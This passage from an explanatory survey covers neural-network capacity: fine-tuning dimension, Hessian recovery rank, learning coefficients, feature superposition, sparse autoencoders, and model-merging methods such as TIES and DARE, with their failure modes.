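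The number of trained parameters needed depends heavily on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models for the same performance, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) trained one to eight parameters on ten models and found that the method mainly affected the Qwen2.5 family. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B initially solved only 1% to 3% of the training problems. In at least 90% of cases, all four attempts at a problem received the same reward, so reinforcement learning had no reward differences to learn from. Within Qwen2.5, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of full fine-tuning.

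Each of the 13 numbers shifts many weights at once, so 13 directions are not equivalent to 13 weights. When Adewuyi and colleagues trained individual weights of smaller Qwen models, 49,000 weights were too few. The experiments differ in other ways, but the choice of directions seems to matter much more than their number.

More directions can even make training fail. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) used reinforcement learning to train LoRA adapters of different ranks on hard mathematical problems. Qwen3-8B solved 79.3% of the test problems with rank 1 and 73.1% with rank 64, but only 4.7% with rank 128. A rank-128 adapter can represent any change that a rank-1 adapter can, so the collapse must have come from the training process, and an earlier study with different settings did not find one. The collapse is therefore weak support for the paper's challenge to the idea that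 fine-tuning needs few directions. An adapter designed to spread its changes over many directions gives better support, since it reached 84.0%, although the rank-1 result shows that most of this performance needs very few.

A low-rank change is also weak evidence of how much of the original model is unused, because the fine-tuned model still relies mostly on the frozen weights. Urdshals and colleagues say it is unclear how the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning relates to the effective dimension of the pretrained model.

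### Directions that mix all the weights

Matveev and colleagues use the Hessian to count the directions that a whole network needs. The Hessian is a table of the second derivatives of the loss for each pair of weights, so unlike Optimal Brain Damage, it also shows how changing two weights together affects the loss.

Matveev and colleagues apply this to a behavioural loss, which measures how far a changed network's outputs are from the original's on a set of probe inputs. For the two outgoing weights of the twin neurons, the Hessian is a 2×2 matrix whose entries all equal c, a value that depends on the temperatures in the probe set. Its eigenvectors are the directions whose effects on the loss do not interact. One raises both weights equally and has a curvature of 2c, while the other raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount and has a curvature of zero. Optimal Brain Damage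 uses only the two diagonal entries, both equal to c, so both weights would appear to matter.

To calculate their measure, the behavioural recovery rank, they sort the directions from the highest curvature to the lowest, start from some reference weights, and move towards the trained weights along the first k directions only:

rebuilt weights = reference + Πₖ(trained − reference)

Πₖ keeps only the part of the change that lies along those k directions. The recovery rank is the smallest k that brings the error within a chosen tolerance. Suppose training gave the twins outgoing weights of 1.7 and 0.3, and the reference is zero. Keeping only the first direction turns them into 1 and 1. Their sum is still 2, so every score stays the same and the recovery rank for these two weights is 1.

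The first experiment used a task of known complexity. A "teacher" network with 10 hidden neurons and random weights produced the correct answers, and "student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden neurons learned to imitate it. Each extra neuron adds 21 parameters to a student. Below the teacher's width, each one raised the recovery rank by 10.8 directions on average, compared with only 1.7 above it. Fitting the location of the slowdown to the data gave an estimate of 9.5 neurons, close to the teacher's 10.

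Pruning did not show this slowdown. When the researchers used magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage or the removal of whole neurons, all without retraining, the number of parameters they had to keep still grew as networks became wider than the teacher.

Two other results limit what this shows. With a much stricter tolerance, the recovery rank also kept growing as students got wider, because many directions with small effects began to matter. When the researchers recalculated the best output weights after each removal, the number of parameters kept by neuron pruning levelled off too, so part of the original gap arose because the remaining neurons had not been allowed to compensate, as the surviving twin does when its outgoing weight rises from 1 to 2. The two methods that remove single weights still had to keep more parameters in wider students.

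The second experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 to 160 neurons each and between 26,506 and 152,970 parameters. The recovery rank kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but remained a small fraction of it. Matveev and colleagues consider this consistent with the networks still being limited by their capacity.

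It is unclear why the wider networks needed more directions. Test accuracy was 96.7% with 64 neurons per layer and 96.9% with 160. The highest accuracy target for the rebuilt networks was 92%, about what a classifier with no hidden neurons achieves. Wider networks may have spread the same solution over more directions. The MNIST experiment also used the random initial weights as its reference instead of zero, which may have contributed, because this choice made the levelling-off less pronounced in the teacher–student experiment. There was also only one training run for each width.

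A low recovery rank does not provide a smaller network, because each direction is a list with one number for every weight. The researchers calculated 12,000 directions for each MNIST network. For the widest network, which has 153,000 weights, storing all the directions would take 1.8 billion numbers. Pruning saves space because it takes little space to record that a weight is zero. A direction takes far more space to record unless the proportions in which it moves the weights follow some simple rule, and whether such a rule exists is an open question.

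Looking for low rank in one matrix at a time can miss this kind of redundancy. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) studied networks that had learned an algorithm. The changes made by training were low-rank when taken together across the whole network, but nearly full-rank within each matrix. Keeping only 50 directions of the change in each matrix preserved 88% of its energy, but accuracy was no better than chance and began to recover only at 80 to 100 directions. Accuracy apparently depended on the combined effect of small components in different matrices.

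### The learning coefficient

Counting directions treats each one as either needed or not, but a network may tolerate large changes in some directions and only small ones in others. The Hessian captures this tolerance only for very small changes. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can produce the same behaviour, measures the volume of nearby weight settings that work almost as well as the trained weights.

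Let V(ε) be the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

apart from a slower logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. If a network has two weights and both matter separately, the good settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If only the sum of the weights matters, as with the twins, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 makes the disc 100 times smaller and the strip only 10 times smaller. In general, a model with d weights and no redundancy has a λ of d/2, and redundancy makes it lower.

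This matters for storage because a larger target is easier to describe. The principle of minimum description length judges a model by the total length of two messages, one that specifies the model and one that encodes the data with the model's help. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, for n data points and under certain conditions, the cost beyond a perfect encoding of the data can be as low as about λ · log n. They also give a less formal argument that the number of bits needed for each weight is about

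bits per weight ≈ (λ / d) · log₂(1/ε)

When ε is 1/1,024, this gives 5 bits per weight for the disc and 2.5 for the strip. These figures depend on the tolerance and leave out constants, so they are not estimates of how much a real weight can store.

The researchers tested the link on the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters and whose developers published copies from many stages of training. They estimated λ for each copy, then rounded its weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Copies with a higher λ needed finer rounding to stay below that increase. The relationship was close to a straight line over a large part of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit).

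The fit is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers left some copies out of it. Both quantities also generally rose during training, so the number of training steps tracked the required precision in much the same way. A loss increase of 0.5 is also large, since it multiplies perplexity by about 1.6. With SVD factorization instead of rounding, the relationship was weaker, and for the largest model the required number of parameters levelled off late in training while λ kept rising. When the researchers removed attention heads, the results were too erratic to compare.

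Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model. Researchers estimate it by making many small random changes to the weights and recording how much the loss rises, and the estimate depends on the settings they choose. But the rounding results do not rely on these estimates, and show that the Pythia models became harder to compress during training.

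## How networks store more features than they have neurons

For each input, a layer with 4,096 neurons outputs 4,096 numbers, its activations. We can treat these as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Many researchers think that language models represent properties of their input, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog, as directions in this space. They call such a property a feature.

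In a 4,096-dimensional space, at most 4,096 directions can all be at right angles to each other, but a language model probably needs many more features than that. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. This causes interference, where an active feature also slightly changes the readings for other features.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to do this. They trained networks to compress n feature values into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then recover them:

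h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of feature values and h is the compressed version. Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction for feature i. The second step uses the same directions to read the features back out, adds a bias to each reading and sets negative results to zero. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance Iᵢ of its feature:

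loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The researchers could choose how sparse the features were, meaning how often each one was zero.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose a single number h records two features, whether a text is in French and whether it mentions a dog, each either present (1) or absent (0). With W = (1, −1), French text raises h by 1 and a mention of a dog lowers it by 1, so a positive h means French text and a negative h means a dog. This works unless a French text mentions a dog, in which case the two cancel out and both features seem absent.

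*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, works out when this arrangement is worthwhile. If each of two features is present in a fraction p of texts, independently of the other, both are present in a fraction p². Both readings are wrong in those texts, so the average error is 2p². If the network stored only one feature and always output zero for the other, the average error would be p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half. For features present in 1% of texts, it makes the error 50 times smaller.

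The arrangement depends on ReLU. Without it, every French text would also produce a reading of −1 for dogs. Elhage and colleagues explain that a network without ReLU never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

### Five features in two dimensions

When Elhage and colleagues trained networks to fit five equally important features into two dimensions, with each feature active on 5% of inputs, the best solution arranged the features' directions as a regular pentagon. Each direction is 72° from its two neighbours and 144° from the other two. For directions of length 1, the overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the other pairs.

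If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. The table shows the readings after ReLU for this input and two others, with no bias added.

| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
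| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a serious error. Feature 2 is absent, but its reading is three times as high as that of either feature that is present.

Such errors are rare if the features are sparse. When each of the five features is active on 5% of inputs, two or more are active together on only 2.3% of inputs, compared with 81% when each is active half the time. The networks trained on dense features like these represented only two of the five, at right angles to each other.

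A negative bias can remove the false readings of 0.31. If the directions have a length of 1.2 and each bias is −0.45, a feature active alone with a value of 1 gives a reading of 0.99, and all other readings are zero. But a feature with a value of 0.5 gives a reading of only 0.27. The trained networks used small negative biases and slightly longer directions in this way.

### How training divides up the dimensions

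Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it takes up:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The numerator depends only on the length of the feature's direction. The denominator is the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with every feature, including itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature that the network does not represent has a capacity of 0. In the pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2 · 0.31² + 2 · 0.81², or about 2.5, so each feature takes up 0.4 of a dimension. The five capacities add up to 2, which is the number of dimensions and the maximum total for any arrangement.

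Training therefore has a fixed budget to divide. It lowers the loss most by giving each feature capacity until a little more would be equally useful for every feature that shares a dimension. Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a simple network that has to calculate a weighted sum of squared features. For sparse features, the best capacity is

Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Here vᵢ is the feature's importance, and k (the kurtosis) is higher for sparser features. The number λ works like a price, which rises until the capacities add up to the number of dimensions.

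The table applies this to five features in two dimensions. All the features in a column are equally sparse.

| Importance | Active on 60% of inputs or more | Active on 9% | Active on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

With dense features, the two most important get a dimension each and the others get none. Sparser features can share dimensions. When features are active on only 1% of inputs, even the least important gets a twentieth of a dimension. The exact numbers are specific to this network, but Scherlis and colleagues found the same broad pattern with other activation functions.

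This model keeps each feature's overall variation constant, so rarer features have larger values when they occur. Without this scaling, a rarer feature would also contribute less to the loss, making it less worth representing. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five pentagon features rarer, the directions of the other four moved closer to its direction. Once it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs.

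### Weak and strong superposition

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) trained similar networks with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. It controlled how many features a network represented by using either weight decay, which makes the network drop features, or a reversed version, which makes the network keep them by pushing every direction towards a length of 1.

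In the weak regime, the network represents roughly as many features as it has dimensions and ignores the rarer ones. Most of its loss comes from the ignored features, so how quickly the loss falls in wider networks depends on how steeply frequency drops from the most common features to the rarest. In the strong regime, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. For a wide range of feature frequencies, this loss was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions.

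The reason is geometrical. Take two random directions of length 1 in m dimensions, and choose the axes so that the second direction lies along the first axis. The overlap is then just the first coordinate of the first direction. The squares of all m coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/m. Training can find better arrangements than random ones, but the average squared overlap of n directions can't be lower than

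(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

Five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 0.375, the lowest possible, compared with 0.5 for random directions. When there are many more features than dimensions, the lowest possible value is almost exactly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap is therefore about 1/64, or 0.016, compared with 0.31 and 0.81 in the pentagon.

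To see whether this applies to real models, Liu and colleagues examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the model's last weight matrix, which has one row per token. These models fit more than 50,000 tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between tokens was roughly proportional to 1/m. The researchers then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

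loss = C / m^α + constant

The constant covers whatever does not depend on the model's size, such as the unpredictability of language. The best fit for α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1.

The overlaps alone are weak evidence, because random directions would also give 1/m. The fit to the loss is more informative, but wider models are usually also deeper, so part of the improvement may come from the extra layers. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fitted separate terms for width and depth, and the losses of the Pythia models were still consistent with 1/m for width. Shi and colleagues point out that Liu and colleagues measured only the last matrix and counted only tokens as features, so the results do not show what causes the loss in the rest of the network.

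### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Without sharing, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the networks represented more than 40 features, although their outputs were approximate.

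Computation has a much tighter limit than storage. If only a few features are active at a time, the number that a layer can represent grows exponentially with its width. In 2024, Adler and Shavit proved a limit for networks that compute ANDs, each of which is 1 if two particular inputs are both on. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of ANDs can grow no faster than

m² / log m

for a fixed number of layers with m neurons each and a fixed number of bits per weight.

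The proof counts how many bits the weights must hold. Suppose a network with d outputs must be able to compute the same d ANDs in any order, depending on how its weights are set. There are d! possible orders, so the weights must be able to hold log₂(d!) bits. A layer with m inputs and m neurons has only about m² weights. If each weight holds 3.6 bits, as in the memorization experiments, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons could compute at most about 220,000 ANDs, which is still far more than one per neuron. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to their limit.

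The limit applies to networks that must be able to compute any order, and a single fixed task can be easier. Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that computes the AND of every pair of inputs. They connect each neuron to a random set of inputs and give it a bias of −1, so that it activates only when at least two of those inputs are on. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair shows whether both are on. The design gives little idea of how large a practical network must be, because the formula for its width contains (log d)⁸, where d is the number of inputs, and this factor is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

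It is less clear when training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe a series of experiments in which networks with 50 neurons had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues (2025) reported that their network did better than one that computes 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that this advantage came from how the experiment mixed the features, and it disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained networks without mixing. When trained to minimize the usual squared error, the network computed half the features and ignored the other half. When trained to minimize the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it used five to seven neurons for each feature, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

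### Counting the features of a language model

Researchers choose the features in a toy network themselves, but in a real model they have to look for them, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them. One autoencoder trained on GPT-4's activations had 16 million latents, 7% of which never activated. Another, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's, had 34 million, of which about 12 million were in use.

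We cannot infer how many features the models have from these figures, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary in advance. The Gemma Scope paper, which presents more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, notes that many of their latents probably overlap, and that 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues describe, a standard autoencoder used 593 latents for the area around a single direction, while one trained to preserve the model's predictions used two. Changing that direction barely affected the model's output after the first token.

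Autoencoders can also miss features. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested them on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but found only three of the directions. A third type found nearly all of them, so the failure depends on the method. On real models, dictionaries whose directions stayed random or almost random scored nearly as well as trained ones on several standard tests. On a test of whether a description of a latent predicts when it activates, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for trained dictionaries. Being able to describe a dictionary's latents may therefore reveal little about which features the model uses.

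### When a layer is full

A layer in strong superposition can nearly always represent one more feature, even though it has no unused dimensions. If a sixth feature with an importance of 1 is added to the network whose five features are each active on 1% of inputs, the formula gives it 0.13 of a dimension. The most important feature keeps its full dimension, and the shares of the other four shrink by 13% to 15%. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, the loss would be spread over many more features, so each would lose much less.

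"Full" then means that interference has become expensive. Training stops adding features when representing another one would raise the loss more than ignoring it. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found this boundary in toy networks with 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of which were active at a time. Narrow networks represented some features and ignored others, even though all were equally useful. Above a certain width, the networks represented all of them. If E features are active at a time, this width grows roughly as

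E · log(n / E)

apart from a constant factor. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the formula gives 265 dimensions. For 50 out of a million, it gives 495, so a hundred times as many features would need less than twice the width. What fills a layer is mainly the number of features active at the same time. The narrower networks also represented more features than they had dimensions, so even a network that has started to drop features is in superposition.

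An unwanted behaviour is difficult to crowd out because there is no fixed number of places for features to fill. A feature that is rarely active causes very little interference, but it still needs weights to detect it and weights to act on it. The limit on stored bits therefore applies even when there is plenty of room for another direction.

The average loss can also understate the harm superposition does. Elhage and colleagues tested networks with small input changes chosen to do the most harm, each at most a tenth of the average input size. As superposition developed, networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes. Ordinary inputs rarely activate many overlapping features together, but an attacker can choose inputs that do.

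If some neurons serve more features than others, those neurons should be harder to prune. In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that give very different outputs for similar inputs. Most neurons' outputs roughly follow a bell curve, but these neurons' outputs do not. In Llama-3-8B, pruning the 3% of neurons that deviated most from a bell curve did far more damage than pruning a random 3%, and performance collapsed when at least 95% of these neurons' weights were removed. Much of the performance returned when the researchers replaced each pruned neuron with 16 versions, each pruned to suit a different group of inputs. This fits the idea that each of these neurons was serving several features, although an unusual spread of outputs is only an indirect sign of how many features a neuron serves.

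### Whether features are the right unit

All these calculations assume that a model's activations are made up of separate features, each with its own direction. Elhage and colleagues offered three possible definitions of a feature but could not settle on one. Some concepts do not fit the assumption. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions, and that changing the position on the circle changed the models' answers. We could count this circle as seven features, two or one, and each choice gives a different capacity. The circle may also consist of ordinary features that tend to occur together.

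Neurons that respond to several unrelated features can occur in a network with room to spare, so they don't prove that it is short of space. If two features have directions at right angles to each other, and each lies halfway between the directions of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that random starting weights can also assign several features to the same neuron, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

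The best evidence from real language models is suggestive. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found neurons in the early layers of Pythia models that responded to many unrelated word combinations. For one compound word, the summed outputs of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other combinations they observed. Superposition should produce this pattern, but they did not try to show that the layer had more features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes. Their artificial features were mostly independent, whereas real features often occur together. When they trained toy networks on features that occur together, the networks tended to place them at right angles, and merged them when space ran short.

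## Combining several models or tasks in one set of weights

Pruning tests for unused capacity by removing parts of a network. The opposite approach is to add tasks until performance drops. The version that takes the least compute is model merging, which combines several fine-tuned models into one model of the same size without further training. If the merged model can do everything its source models could, the weights had enough capacity for all of it. If it can't, either the network lacked capacity or the merging method combined the models badly.

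### Task vectors

Merging usually works with the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls these changes a task vector, and other papers call them delta parameters:

τ = fine-tuned weights − weights before fine-tuning

The models must all come from the same pretrained model. If θ₀ stands for its weights and there are K task vectors, the two simplest ways of merging are

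averaging: θ = θ₀ + (τ₁ + … + τ_K) / K

task arithmetic: θ = θ₀ + λ · (τ₁ + … + τ_K)

where λ is a number that developers usually choose by testing a few values.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, point out that both methods can weaken important changes. If one task needs a large change to a weight and the other tasks hardly touch it, averaging shrinks the change. If two tasks move the weight in opposite directions, the changes partly cancel. Their method has three steps:

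1. Keep only the largest changes in each task vector, typically the top 20%, and set the others to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average the changes that have this sign and ignore the others.

The result is multiplied by λ and added to θ₀. Eleven fine-tuned models performed about as well with only the largest 20% of their changes, so the first step does little harm.

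Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, drop changes at random instead. Their method, DARE, sets each change to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). Any of the other methods can then merge the results.

Suppose a model has four weights, and fine-tuning on tasks A and B changed them as the first two rows of the table show. Here λ is 1, TIES keeps half of each task's changes, and DARE drops half of them.

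| Change to each weight | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Task B | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Averaging | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| TIES | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| DARE, then task arithmetic | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Averaging reduces task A's change to the first weight from 0.8 to 0.2. TIES keeps all of that change but discards task B's change to the same weight. The DARE row shows one possible random draw, which kept task A's changes to weights 1 and 4 and task B's changes to weights 2 and 3. It differs greatly from the task arithmetic row because DARE relies on averaging over thousands of weights.

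### Dropping most of a change

Yu and colleagues first applied DARE to single models. They could usually drop 90% of the changes with little loss of performance. WizardMath-70B, a mathematics model with 70 billion parameters, still worked well after 99% of them were dropped, but the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters did not. Without the rescaling, dropping even 30% or 40% noticeably hurt performance.

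To see why this works, consider how fine-tuning affects one output of a layer. The output changes by a sum of terms, each a weight's change multiplied by its input. Dropping some terms and enlarging the others leaves the expected value of the sum as it was, and with many terms the actual value is usually close to it. If the sum has n equal terms, the typical error as a share of the sum is

√(p / ((1 − p) · n))

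For a layer with 4,096 inputs, this error is 5% when DARE drops 90% of the changes and 16% when it drops 99%. For a layer with 768 inputs, the error is 36% when DARE drops 99%. Real errors are larger, because terms with opposite signs cancel in the sum but not in the error. Larger models have wider layers, which may partly explain why they tolerate more dropping.

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, studied where the method fails. They dropped 99% of the changes in BERT, an older and much smaller language model. Its score on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, fell from 56.2 to 4.3. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 51.0%, about what guessing would achieve. They attribute such failures to large changes and to the rescaling, which at this rate multiplies the surviving changes by 100. With a smaller multiplier,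 chosen using held-out examples, BERT scored 49.0 on CoLA and 85.6% on SST-2. So a random 1% of the changes was nearly enough, but the original rescaling added too much noise.

DARE also fails on the larger weight changes that longer training produces. Code Llama is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, mostly of code, and WizardCoder-Python-13B is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama. WizardCoder's weights usually differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002 but often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When Yu and colleagues measured the changes from Llama 2, dropping 10% of them reduced WizardCoder's score on a programming test from 63.4% to zero.

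A model's weights may not be redundant even when nearly all of the changes fine-tuning made to them are. When Yu and colleagues dropped 10% of the fine-tuned weights themselves, the accuracy of WizardMath-13B on the GSM8K word problems fell from 64.2% to 0.4%. Dropping a change returns a weight to its pretrained value, which already worked well for most purposes, while dropping the weight removes the pretrained value too. The 99% result therefore shows how little fine-tuning had to add, as very small LoRA adapters also do, and not that 99% of the weights are free for other tasks. The 10% result doesn't show that the model needs nearly all its weights either, since more careful methods can remove half of them.

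### What more models add

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how the results of merging depend on the number of models. They took Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and fine-tuned nine specialists, or experts, at each size. Five specialized in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in programming. From these they made 10,866 merged models, using averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. For all four methods, the average loss closely followed the formula

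loss = L* + B / N^β + (A / N^γ) / (k + b)

where N is the model's size, k is the number of experts merged, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first two terms form a floor that falls as models get larger but that no number of experts can lower. The last term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, and is also smaller for larger models.

They explain the 1/k rate by splitting each task vector into a part that all the experts share and a part specific to one expert. Averaging k task vectors leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the specific parts by k. For small changes to the weights, the extra loss is proportional to this variance, so it also falls as 1/k.

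This result doesn't measure how many experts fit into a network. The experts' contributions always add up to the same total, so each new expert reduces the others' influence and the network never has to hold more. Most of the gains came from the first five or six experts, but any quantity that falls as 1/k, where k is the number of experts, has made 80% of its total possible improvement by k = 5. The experts also had a lot in common because they all learned from solutions written by one model, DeepSeek-R1. The formula describes averages over many combinations of experts, so it can fit well even if some combinations fail.

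Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, propose an upper bound on the number of models worth merging. They assume that the changes in every expert follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and that any two experts have the same correlation ρ. The average of n experts then has a variance of

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

which levels off at ρσ². If each additional expert has to reduce the variance by at least Δ, they conclude that

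n ≤ σ² · (1 − ρ) / Δ

The bound depends on Δ, which the researcher chooses, so it is a rule for when to stop adding experts rather than a limit on capacity. It is also loose. With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.2 and Δ = 0.02, it allows up to 40 experts, although adding the seventh already reduces the variance by less than 0.02.

Their experiments showed diminishing returns. With a merging method called GENOME, accuracy on a set of commonsense questions was 64.5% with two adapters, 71.1% with six and 69.9% with ten. On five other tests, ten adapters did about as well as four or six. If six adapters had filled the model, adding four more should have reduced accuracy by more than this.

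### Combinations that collapse

Some merges fail badly. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight pretrained models separately on each of eight language tasks, then merged the fine-tuned versions of each model using five methods. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B on five of the tasks, before and after merging all eight fine-tuned versions.

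| Task | Separate model | Averaging | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (positive or negative review) | 97.1% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 92.4% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another) | 91.9% | 90.1% | 88.2% | 57.8% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 95.9% | 89.0% | 81.5% | 50.5% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same) | 88.7% | 62.4% | 70.8% | 76.0% |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to) | 84.5% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 19.7% |

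The WNLI scores are hard to explain by a lack of capacity. Each question has only two possible answers, so a model that had lost the skill should score around 50%. The merged model scored 12.7%, which suggests that it systematically gave the opposite answer or answered in a format that was marked wrong.

Cao and colleagues also merged 25 random groups of eight LoRA adapters. In about two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its original score, and only one group kept every task within 10%. The size of the loss depended strongly on the task. They found that the merging method had no significant effect, although DARE did much worse than the other methods on several of the pretrained models.

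To find out what predicts a collapse, they merged all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B models. They tried four measures of how much two task vectors conflict, such as the share of weights they move in opposite directions. None was significantly correlated with the loss from merging (p-values from 0.085 to 0.98). They also gave both models in each pair the same inputs and measured the distance between their last-layer activations. This distance predicted the loss for four of the five merging methods (p ≤ 0.006), but not for DARE (p = 0.145).

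A theorem supports this claim. If two models' activations are a distance Δ apart, a merged model's activations must be at least Δ/2 from one of them, so the larger of the two squared errors is at least Δ²/4. This bound holds however many weights the merged model has. But it limits only how closely one model can imitate the activations of both, and a model trained on both tasks might solve them with different activations.

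The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems that particular tasks clash. The 28 pairs come from only eight models, so they are not independent. The WNLI model's activations were also far from those of nearly every other model. The measure may therefore mostly identify models that fine-tuning has changed in an unusual way, regardless of which models they are merged with.

### Whether the network was full

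The best evidence that a lack of capacity is not the main cause of merging failures comes from training one model on all the tasks together. Yadav and colleagues did this for T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, and for ViT-L/14, an image model.

| Model or method | T5-Large | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 88.8% | 94.2% |
| One model trained on all tasks | 88.1% | 93.5% |
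| TIES | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 73.3% | 84.5% |
| Averaging | 59.6% | 79.6% |

One set of weights could do all the tasks almost as well as separate models. Most of the performance lost in merging must therefore come from how the methods combine the weights.

The size a merged model needs is a very misleading measure of how much capacity its tasks require. In *Navigating the Accuracy-Size Trade-Off with Flexible Model Merging*, Dhasade, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2025) merged only some of the blocks in a set of image models and kept separate copies of the others. To get close to the accuracy of separate models, they needed about six times the size of one model for eight tasks and 23.5 times for 30 tasks, which would suggest that each task needs about three quarters of a network. But when Yadav and colleagues trained a single network of the same type, ViT-B/32, on all their tasks,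 it scored 88.9%, compared with 90.5% for separate networks.

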